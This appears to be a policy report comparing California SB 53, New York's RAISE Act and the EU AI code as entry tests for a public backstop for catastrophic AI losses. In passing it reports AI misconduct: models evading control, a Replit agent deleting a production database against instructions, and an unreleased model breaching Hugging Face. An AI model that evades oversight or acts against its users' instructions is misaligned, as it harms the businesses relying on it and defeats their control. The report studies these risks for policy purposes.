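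A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The revenue of Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is therefore included. A minority investor's revenue isn't included unless that investor controls the developer.

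Revenue measures what a company sold last year, which has little to do with how much damage its model could do. A start-up can spend billions of dollars from investors on training before it has many customers. A developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it, even if millions of people use it. Some of the danger also comes from models that a company uses only internally.

The test also works with a delay. If a frontier developer earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027, neither state law would require it to have a safety framework until January 2028. By then the developer might have released several models.

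The exemption is a particular problem for a backstop because a company with little revenue is less able to pay for a disaster. More of the loss would fall on its insurers, the industry pool and the government, so the scheme would have more reason to examine that company than to examine Alphabet.

The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." This aim explains the computing threshold better than the revenue threshold, because even a small company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is probably not far behind the frontier. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

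New York adopted the revenue test later, when the amendment replaced the original test of spending on computing. Governor Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Spending on computing was the better measure for a backstop because it is at least related to what the company built.

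Revenue has practical advantages over computing power as a test. A company knows last year's revenue before the new year's duties begin, and a listed company publishes audited accounts, while often only the developer knows how much computing it used. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider in its yearly review whether a company can predict its status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. But many AI developers are private companies whose revenue outsiders can't check either.

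### Where the developer must operate

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ..." It covers a California laboratory whose customers use its model in Manhattan, but would not cover a laboratory that trained a model elsewhere, used it only in its own offices outside New York and never released it. A federal backstop might still have to pay if that model escaped and caused damage in New York.

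SB 53 has no territorial clause. Morrison Foerster concludes that it may therefore apply to developers outside California. Applying it to them would be open to the same commerce objection as the RAISE Act. A scheme meant to treat all American developers alike could not safely rely on either law to cover them all.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing power, and a related institute. California has no equivalent exemption, but SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer working on defense contracts might therefore comply fully with SB 53 while meeting fewer of its requirements than its competitors do.

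### Europe's lower threshold

The EU rules begin at one tenth of the computing power set in the state laws. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to carry systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider can challenge this presumption, but must show from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its size (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

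The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Neither state law gives an official this power. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a copy of the relevant annex, lists factors including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and computing power. If DeepSeek's V3 had turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could have brought it under the safety duties by designating it, while California would have had to amend its statute. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes 10^25 as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

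Developers still have safety duties if they release a model's weights, the numerical values that anyone can then download and run. The AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The state laws have no open-source exemption, and under both, letting someone else use, modify or copy a frontier model generally counts as deploying it.

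It is less clear whether the rules cover companies that fine-tune someone else's model. The state laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to cross the threshold. The natural reading is that a fine-tuner counts only its own computing, which will almost never reach 10^26 operations. But someone could argue otherwise, because the laws add the computing used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, was clearer because it had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.

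In Europe, a model that its provider trains further still counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. That company then takes on all the safety duties if the original model carries systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

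The one-third rule can set very different thresholds for fine-tuners of the same model. A fine-tuner that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of 10^25 operations as its threshold, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a fine-tuner that knew this could use up to 10^26 before becoming a provider, while one that didn't would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^24, about a thirtieth as much. Stripping the safety training out of an open-weight model takes far less compute than either threshold, so a company could make a model considerably more dangerous and have no duties under any of the three regimes.

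### Who has signed the European safety chapter

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only part of the code, but this would not count against it because that part covers the chapter relevant to a backstop.

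Meta was still missing from the September list, and so were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* confirmed in October that Meta's refusal stood. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported in August that Meta had accepted a different EU code, on labeling AI-generated content.

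Signing the EU Code is weak evidence that a company belongs in a scheme for frontier developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider with no systemic-risk model, and no plan to build one, may still sign the safety chapter and name the models it will apply the measures to. Companies can sign or withdraw at any time. A developer could therefore sign a week before applying for cover and withdraw a week after receiving it, unless the policy required it to remain a signatory or to tell the insurer if it withdrew.

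The Commission expects a company that has not signed to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) adds that companies that decline to sign miss out on the legal certainty that signatories get.

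The Commission began using these powers in late August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies and that a request does not establish a violation.

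The scheme could ask an applicant like Meta for its gap analysis and its answers to the AI Office. The AI Act limits what European officials may disclose, but the applicant can share its own submissions. Staff would then have to judge an unusual set of measures without a common text to check it against, which would take longer and make Meta harder to compare with its competitors. The scheme should not treat the refusal to sign the code as a sign of poor safety, since Meta objected to European regulation, and SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

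### How different applicants fare

The table applies the thresholds to six kinds of applicant. Developers seldom publish their computing totals, so the placement of named companies is partly inferred. The RAISE Act column reflects the law in force from 1 January 2027.

| Applicant | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta | All duties | All duties, plus registration, for models in New York | Safety duties apply. All four except Meta have signed |
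| Developer above 10^26 with revenue under $500 million, such as a well-funded start-up with few sales | Basic report, incident reports and whistleblower rules, but no safety framework | Basic report and incident reports, but no framework or registration | Safety duties apply if it offers the model in the EU |
| Developer between 10^25 and 10^26, the range of Meta's Llama 3.1 | None | None | Safety duties apply unless it rebuts the presumption |
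| Foreign open-weight developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba | Depends on computing and revenue; reach outside California untested | Same thresholds, if the model operates in New York | Depends on computing or designation. Neither company has signed |
| Company that fine-tunes another's model | Probably none | Probably none | None unless it uses over a third of the original computing |
| Business that only uses a model, such as a hospital | None | None | None as a model provider |

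The state laws and the EU rules differ most on the second and third rows. A start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations needs no safety framework in California or New York, but it would have the full European safety duties if it sold the model in the EU. If the backstop accepted compliance with any one of the three regimes, that start-up could choose the American rules and submit a basic report.

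### Two errors from a borrowed threshold

If the entry test required a safety framework "published under SB 53," it could exclude a developer with $400 million in revenue, which has no duty to publish one. The developer could publish a framework voluntarily, but a strict official might decide that a voluntary framework was not published *under* the law. Requiring applicants to appear on New York's register would be even harsher, because the register is only for large developers.

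If the test instead required applicants to be "in compliance with SB 53," the same developer would pass without a framework. A company that had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations would pass without doing anything, because it would have no duties to breach. Wrongly admitting a developer is more serious than wrongly excluding one, because the government would take on the risk of a developer that nobody had examined. The test would also attract the wrong customers, since the developers with the fewest safety documents would need the least effort to get cover.

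The second error can happen inside a large company too. A safety framework under the state laws must apply to the developer's frontier models, and Muse Glimmer is very unlikely to be one. If the backstop insured all of Meta's losses because Meta had passed the test for its largest models, it would also cover harm from Muse Glimmer, which the framework might never mention. The policy should either name the models it covers or require the framework to include every model whose losses the government might pay.

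A scheme could avoid most of these problems by copying the duties without the thresholds. Every developer that applied would have to meet the duties of a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue or total computing use. The EU code already allows something similar by letting companies sign the safety chapter for models that don't carry systemic risk.

The California legislature's worry about small companies matters less in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that found the work too expensive could decline the insurance. It would matter again if every developer had to buy in, as in Trout's 2024 indemnity proposal. Removing the thresholds would also leave the scheme to check smaller developers by itself, since they do not send any state office a safety framework or a risk summary.

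Applying the same duties to hospitals and fine-tuners would make little sense. A hospital can't assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A fine-tuner can test its own changes and promise to keep the original safeguards, but it can't answer for another company's training. The scheme would need a separate condition for fine-tuners, which none of the three regimes provides for ordinary amounts of fine-tuning.

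### New York's register

New York's register would give a scheme a useful but incomplete list of developers. It will include only large frontier developers that have filed the disclosure statement required from January 2027. It will omit smaller frontier developers, large ones with no models in New York, and any that ignore the law or wrongly believe they are below its thresholds.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model," a term the Act never defines, so a company might dispute whether the penalty applies to it.

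A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any of the reported information changes. The statute doesn't require the developer to list its models, computing totals or revenue, but the office controls the form and may require any information it chooses. If the office asked each developer to name its frontier models, an insurer could at least check whether the model in an application had been reported to New York.

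The register might be more useful for collecting money than for admitting applicants. New York will charge the office's running costs to the large developers in proportionate shares, so the office will need to know who they are and how to divide the bill. An industry pool that collected contributions after a disaster would have the same task. The pool would still have to find the smaller developers and decide what each should pay.

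## Which harms the rules address and which losses a backstop would pay

Copying the duties without the thresholds would bring the right developers into the test, but the duties concern only particular kinds of harm. A developer could carry out every required assessment and never examine the loss that the government ends up paying for. The state laws define the relevant harm narrowly and the EU code defines it broadly, but neither definition clearly includes a loss that greatly worries insurers, in which one fault in a popular model costs thousands of businesses money in the same week.

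### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

The safety duties in both state laws mostly concern "catastrophic risk." AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, contains the definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a developer building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. That activity must materially contribute either to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Finally, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

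- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by deception) if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or its user

A risk has to meet all of these conditions. If a model gave bad medical advice to thousands of patients and 100 of them died, the number of deaths would be high enough, but the model would have done none of the three things on the list.

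The definition also has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form outside a general-purpose model. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not assess what might go wrong when a federal agency lawfully uses its model. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

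Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data should count toward the $1 billion, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. Neither law mentions the income a business loses while it can't operate, and a court might well decide that lost income is not damage to property. Many AI losses would be of this kind. Trout and colleagues find that insurers' current exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) is concentrated in policies that cover purely financial losses, such as cyber and professional liability insurance.

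The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, uses substantially the same definition, which Cooley confirms New York copied from California. The differences are in other clauses, such as California's whistleblower chapter, which applies the definition to any general-purpose model, not only frontier models. A safety employee at a frontier developer therefore has legal protection when reporting a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller models, even though the developer had no duty to assess that danger.

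New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. SB 53 has no such clause, though a developer could presumably make the same argument in a California court. The argument matters to a backstop because liability insurance normally pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible.

### Systemic risk in the EU code

The EU code requires each signatory to assess four risks, regardless of its own view of its model. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

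The first three of the EU Code's four categories resemble the state laws' list but cover more. The weapons category includes accidents as well as attacks, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The cyber category covers models that enable large, sophisticated attacks, even if a human hacker directs the model throughout. Under the state laws, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Manipulation has no direct counterpart in the state definition, although a model that tricked people out of their money could fall under theft. None of the four categories sets a threshold for deaths or financial losses, or requires the harm to come from a single incident.

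*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) then requires a signatory to look for other risks. The signatory first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must take account of incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. It then analyzes the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. For each systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen and do a full analysis that includes testing the model and estimating the risk.

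The code's examples for the list include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, threats to economic security, discrimination and harm to animals. Some of these matter greatly to society but would rarely produce an insurance claim in the tens of billions of dollars. Major accidents, infrastructure damage and threats to economic security are the most useful examples for a backstop, because the state definition covers them only when the model also does one of the things that definition lists.

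The code also has limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that use the model. The second condition could exclude a danger confined to the United States, such as one from a version sold only to American customers. The first condition is a bigger problem, because a model can do widespread damage by failing at simple work.

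### Accumulation risk

The backstop proposals start from losses that insurers can't carry. Trout and colleagues list the collapse of critical infrastructure, attacks with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems, which match the regulators' lists fairly closely. CSIS describes its proposed backstop more generally, as cover for "catastrophic, correlated AI losses," and compares the losses from a single model failure to those from terrorism or a pandemic.

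An example shows why insurers fear this. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of an AI error that costs $400,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $40 million. The number of claims will be between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20, so the insurer can set a price with some confidence.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the errors come from a fault in that model that has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year. The average cost is still $40 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $4 billion in a year when the fault occurs, which equals 100 years of premiums set at the average cost. Signing up more customers who use the same model increases that loss without making it less likely.

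Insurers call this accumulation risk because a single cause can produce losses across many policies that looked separate when they were sold. One source of it is the small number of model providers, and Trout and colleagues add failures that emerge when many AI agents interact. The individual losses can be ordinary. One of their examples is a coding agent made by the company Replit, which deleted a customer's production database after being told to freeze all changes. A government would not need to insure that accident, but it might have to step in if the same thing happened at 200,000 companies in a week.

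There is a good argument for including such losses in a backstop. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years if it set off an economic slowdown. They name insurers suddenly withdrawing cover as one cause of such a slowdown, citing the halt in construction projects after terrorism insurance collapsed in 2001. A backstop could give insurers a reason to stay in the market, though it would not replace the lost output.

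Yet the same report advises insurers to exclude accumulation risks they can't currently insure, such as losses from failures at upstream model providers. If insurers take that advice, a backstop that pays only above private policies won't pay for these losses, because no private policy will cover them. Congress could require insurers to offer the cover, as it does for terrorism. That would make insurers liable again for losses nobody knows how to price, up to the amount they must pay before the government does.

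### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose a model helps a small group produce and release a pathogen, and 2,000 people die. A large frontier developer in California or New York would have had to assess this risk if it was foreseeable and the model's help was at expert level. Every signatory of the EU code would have had to assess it too.

The developer's best objection under the state laws would be that the information was already public. This would be a strong objection if the model had only repeated a textbook, but a weak one if it had worked out why the group's experiments kept failing, since no public source is likely to contain that advice. The EU code's weapons category has no exclusion for public information, but it focuses on whether the model *significantly* lowers the barriers for an attacker or increases the impact of an attack.

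A backstop would probably aim to cover this disaster, since Trout and colleagues use biological weapons as an example of a loss beyond private markets. They also think insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse, so private companies may offer little cover beneath the public layer. The larger obstacle is that the developer could argue that the attackers caused the deaths. If a court agreed, a backstop for developers' liability would pay the victims nothing. Price-Anderson addresses a similar problem by having nuclear operators waive certain defenses after an extraordinary accident, including that they were not at fault. An AI statute could copy that rule and extend it to harm that criminals cause with a developer's model.

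### A cyberattack by a model

In the second loss, an agent doing routine work breaks into a large cloud company on its own initiative and destroys $55 billion worth of customers' data. The state definition clearly covers this, because the model commits a cyberattack without human oversight and probably evades its user's control. The EU code covers it under both cyber offense and loss of control. A developer could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. Trout and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

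A backstop would probably pay here, with less argument over responsibility than in the biological case, because there is no human attacker to blame.

The answer changes if a criminal gang chooses the target and approves each step. The damage is the same, but because a human supervised the attack, a developer in California or New York could argue that it had no duty to assess the risk. The EU code would still have required an assessment. Many real attacks would fall in between, for instance if the gang picked a target and then left the model to work alone for a week, and neither state law defines how much supervision is "meaningful." A backstop above ordinary business insurance might well pay in all of these cases, unless a foreign government was behind the gang and insurers relied on their war exclusions. The European wording is therefore safer to borrow for cyberattacks.

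The phrase "single incident" is also ambiguous. If a model ran 20,000 frauds of $100,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but the state laws don't specify whether that is one incident or 20,000. Insurance contracts handle this with aggregation clauses, which state when many losses count as one event. Trout and colleagues suggest considering AI policy terms that specify what unites the losses. A backstop statute would need the same kind of clause, perhaps one that groups all losses caused by one version of a model within a fixed period.

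### A week-long fault at a major provider

In the third case, a provider releases an update that introduces small errors into invoices, tax filings and stock orders. It withdraws the update after a week, but by then 200,000 businesses have lost an average of $300,000 each. The losses total $60 billion, more than private insurers could be expected to carry.

The state laws would not have required anyone to assess this risk, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control. A model that is merely wrong or offline does not fit the laws' definition, however much damage it causes. A fault that makes agents ignore their instructions, as Replit's did, arguably could fit, because the agents might then be evading their users' control.

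The EU code is less clear. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes unreliable performance and the number of businesses that use a model, and its examples include economic security. A careful signatory would therefore at least list a widespread fault as a candidate risk. But it could then drop the fault by arguing that invoice errors are not specific to high-impact capabilities, since a much weaker model can make them too. An outage caused by a failure in the provider's data centers has even less to do with the model's capabilities.

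The experts who led the drafting of the chapter lend some support to that narrow reading. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they suggest the Commission could state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. But businesses arguably hand important work to these models because they are so capable, and the code calls for a broad reading that serves its purpose. The AI Office might accept that argument, but until it does, a developer can plausibly satisfy all three sets of rules without having estimated what a week of bad output would cost its customers.

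It is also unclear whether a backstop would pay for this loss. CSIS recommends a scheme modeled on Price-Anderson, but elsewhere in the same paper it calls for one modeled on the terrorism program. A Price-Anderson scheme would cover the developer's liability. CSIS notes that AI vendors limit their liability by contract and leave the remaining risk with their business customers, so the developer might owe only a small part of the $60 billion. A terrorism-style scheme would sit above the customers' own policies and would probably pay, but only if insurers had not excluded failures at model providers. The public would then bear a very large loss that no rule had clearly required the developer to examine.

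### The EU code as a test for developers

Trout and colleagues had a sound reason to set the EU code aside for businesses that build and use AI agents. Samwald and colleagues state in the code's recitals that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk and does not apply to AI systems. An airline's insurer wants to know what the airline's agent may do without approval, which tools it can reach and whether outsiders can trick it with hidden instructions. The insurer would learn little of this from a developer's assessment of its underlying model.

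The code suits a backstop for the developers themselves much better, because it is already addressed to them. It also fits the mutual that Trout and colleagues propose for developers, because the losses the mutual would cover (from weapons, infrastructure collapse and loss of control) closely match the risks that a signatory must assess or consider. Although the chapter applies only to models, under its recitals developers should also consider the software around a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

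The code is a less suitable test for a developers' backstop that also covers accumulated faults. Congress could exclude those faults so that the cover matches the test, but this would leave out the correlated losses that CSIS most wants the government to take on. Otherwise, the scheme would need an extra condition. Each applicant could estimate the losses, by industry, from a week-long fault in its most widely used model and show how quickly it could detect and withdraw a bad update. Developers are better placed to make that estimate than insurers, who, as CSIS points out, often can't see which models their customers are running.

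## Safety frameworks written by the developers themselves

Both state laws require a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, which they define as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." The risk assessments that the laws require all follow this framework. If a backstop accepted it as the entry test, each applicant would have written most of the conditions on its own public cover.

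### The ten subjects in SB 53

The part of SB 53 that governs frameworks, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The table lists these subjects beside the choices the statute leaves to the developer.

| Subject the framework must describe | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to use, and how closely to follow them |
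| Thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie and how to test for them |
| Safeguards applied after those assessments | Which safeguards to use and how strong they are |
| Review of assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Who does the review and which results would stop a release |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to use, how often and for which models |
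| Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs a new report |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Which attackers to defend against |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to look for incidents and what to do about them |
| Internal governance | Who is responsible and how much authority they have |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight | How closely to watch internal use |

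The thresholds, the safeguards and the release decision matter most to an insurer because they determine how dangerous a model the developer is willing to release. SB 53 doesn't set any of them. A developer may use one threshold or several, and the statute doesn't require it to delay releasing a model that crosses a threshold.

The duty to cover internal use also helps a backstop, because a model can cause damage before any customer has access to it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

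The law does set modest minimum requirements. A document with no thresholds or safeguards would hardly count as protocols for mitigating risk. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the ban on materially false statements also covers what a large developer says about following its framework, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. These rules should prevent a developer from publishing an empty framework or lying about its safeguards, but they still allow it to publish an accurate description of weak ones.

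An earlier version of California's bill, preserved in the Legislature's record, would have required a safety protocol that described the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail." Legislators dropped that phrase before they passed the bill.

### What New York words differently

New York's list has the same ten subjects as California's in almost the same words, but the sentence introducing them differs. The New York State Senate's bill requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each subject, while California requires one that describes how the developer "approaches" it.

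The change could matter in a dispute. "In detail" gives the regulator a reason to reject a single vague paragraph about safeguards. "Handles" also suggests a working procedure, while a developer could describe its "approach" to a problem it hasn't solved. However, the Act takes effect only in January 2027, so no court has decided how much detail is enough. A very detailed account of a weak safeguard would still satisfy the Act.

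New York's new office could use its power over reporting to make developers send it the framework directly, but probably not to demand a particular safeguard. The office has a little more control over the summaries of risk from internal use, because a developer needs its agreement to send them on a schedule other than every three months. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing.

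A developer that operates in both states will probably write one framework that follows New York's wording. A backstop that adopts the framework requirement should use that wording as well, since it would require nothing extra of a careful developer.

### Adherence and adequacy

A framework can fail an insurer in two ways. In a failure of adherence, the developer may not do what it promised. In a failure of adequacy, the developer may do everything it promised, but the risk is still too high because it didn't promise enough.

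Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a filter will block 80 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and the filter blocks 85 percent. The developer has kept its promise, but if each attempt is independent, a user who asks ten times has about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A second developer breaks its promise by blocking 99.5 percent of requests instead of 99.9 percent, yet the same user would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting an answer in ten attempts. An entry test based only on adherence would admit the first developer and reject the second, even though the second is safer to insure.

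Both state laws mainly require a large developer to comply with its own framework, and New York's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Neither law has an official decide whether the framework is good enough. Both use the word "adequacy" only when requiring the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards. New York's original limit on releases that posed an unreasonable risk was a test of adequacy, but the March 2026 amendment removed it.

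California's legislators seem to have understood that SB 53 makes a developer's level of care public but lets the developer choose that level. The law's findings give more transparency as the aim and add that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care."

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, drafted a template safety framework for companies to fill in, drawing mainly on the EU safety chapter and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies (METR, 2025). METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either set of rules, and says it doesn't believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore fill in every gap in a template organized around the legal requirements and still have a framework that METR considers inadequate.

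### How far the EU code goes beyond this

CSET calls the EU chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter also relies on a developer-written document, but it sets rules for what the developer must conclude before going ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarizes the chapter's ten commitments, most of which deal with assessing and controlling risk.

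A signatory's tests for each systemic risk must be at least state of the art, and the signatory must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Samwald and colleagues list several acceptable formats for the estimate. One combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, which is almost exactly what an insurer needs to set a price. But a signatory may instead use a label such as "moderate," which is nearly useless for pricing.

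The signatory then has to decide whether each risk is acceptable. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, it sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It has to explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or attackers find a way around the safeguards. It also estimates when a model will pass the highest tier that its existing models have reached. An insurer writing a one-year policy would want to know whether that date falls within the year.

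A signatory to the EU code may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Neither state law contains a rule like this. In the example of the two filters, the first developer could satisfy SB 53 by blocking 85 percent of requests, but the EU code would also require it to explain why a safeguard that a patient user can get past is "sufficiently robust" under deliberate attack.

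The code is also more specific about security and governance. A signatory must name the kinds of attackers it aims to keep out, including outsiders and its own staff, and then either adopt the measures in an appendix or find others that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt from these security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. A signatory can meet its governance duty by following a set structure in which the senior executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe whatever governance arrangement it has.

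A signatory must send the AI Office a separate report for each model, justifying why the risks are acceptable and specifying the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. The report also includes the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, and a description of the safeguards and their limits. The signatory must update the report if the justification weakens, and normally every six months for its most capable models. A backstop could require a developer to notify its insurer when one of the listed failure conditions occurs.

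A signatory to the EU Code of Practice must assess its own framework at least once a year after it releases a model, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that it is no longer following the framework. The signatory must determine whether the framework is adequate and, separately, whether it has followed the framework, including every departure and the reasons for it. The state laws also require a yearly review, but they don't specify what it must examine.

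The EU code puts much more pressure on a developer than the state laws do, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A signatory proposes its own risk tiers and makes the first judgment about whether it has met them. The AI Office receives the signatory's report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The office doesn't approve the model before release. It can ask questions, demand more evidence and require changes under the AI Act, but customers may already be using the model by then.

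The code's standards are also somewhat circular. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available at the time. If the whole industry adopted weak safeguards, a signatory could defend its own by pointing to its competitors. The AI Office could answer that the code requires measures suitable for controlling the risk, whatever other companies do. That is the better argument, but the office would have to make it case by case.

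### How two companies treat the same risk

Chemical and biological weapons are a good subject for comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic both divide the risk into two levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies its levels, "High" and "Critical," to all three areas it tracks: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Anthropic column comes from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July.

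| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | A model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe |
| What the company promises at that level | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters, controls on exempted users and security against theft |
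| Upper level | A model could create unprecedented new routes to severe harm | A model could replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| What the company promises at that level | Safeguards during development as well | The same protections applied to more uses, plus proposals to governments for detecting such threats |

OpenAI promises a result, a small enough remaining risk, and its own staff judge whether it has been achieved. According to The Decoder, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards suffice and makes recommendations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic still found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against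 misuse.

Anthropic's promise is more about particular measures, so an insurer could check whether the filters and the program for vetting exempted users exist. At the upper level, however, Anthropic recommends more for the whole industry than it promises to do alone. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't use their models to cause this kind of catastrophe. It expects this to require security near level four of a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Anthropic says it can't commit to that standard unconditionally if its competitors don't.

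The developers' thresholds for cyberattacks are harder to compare. OpenAI has High and Critical levels, but the same critic worried that the High level requires a model to automate attacks, when models might greatly help human hackers well before that. The other thresholds in Anthropic's table include sabotage by misaligned AI systems and the automation of research, and neither measures hacking ability directly. A scheme designed mainly for cyberattacks therefore couldn't rely on that table alone.

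An insurance scheme would also need to ask for the right document. Anthropic uses its policy for the risks it considers most important, and covers catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. If a scheme asked for "the developer's safety framework," the company might send the document with the stronger promises and later argue that only the other one was binding.

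Both companies could comply fully with SB 53 on these terms, since each would publish its thresholds and safeguards and follow them. But the government would be relying on one company's judgment of the remaining risk and on the other's list of protections.

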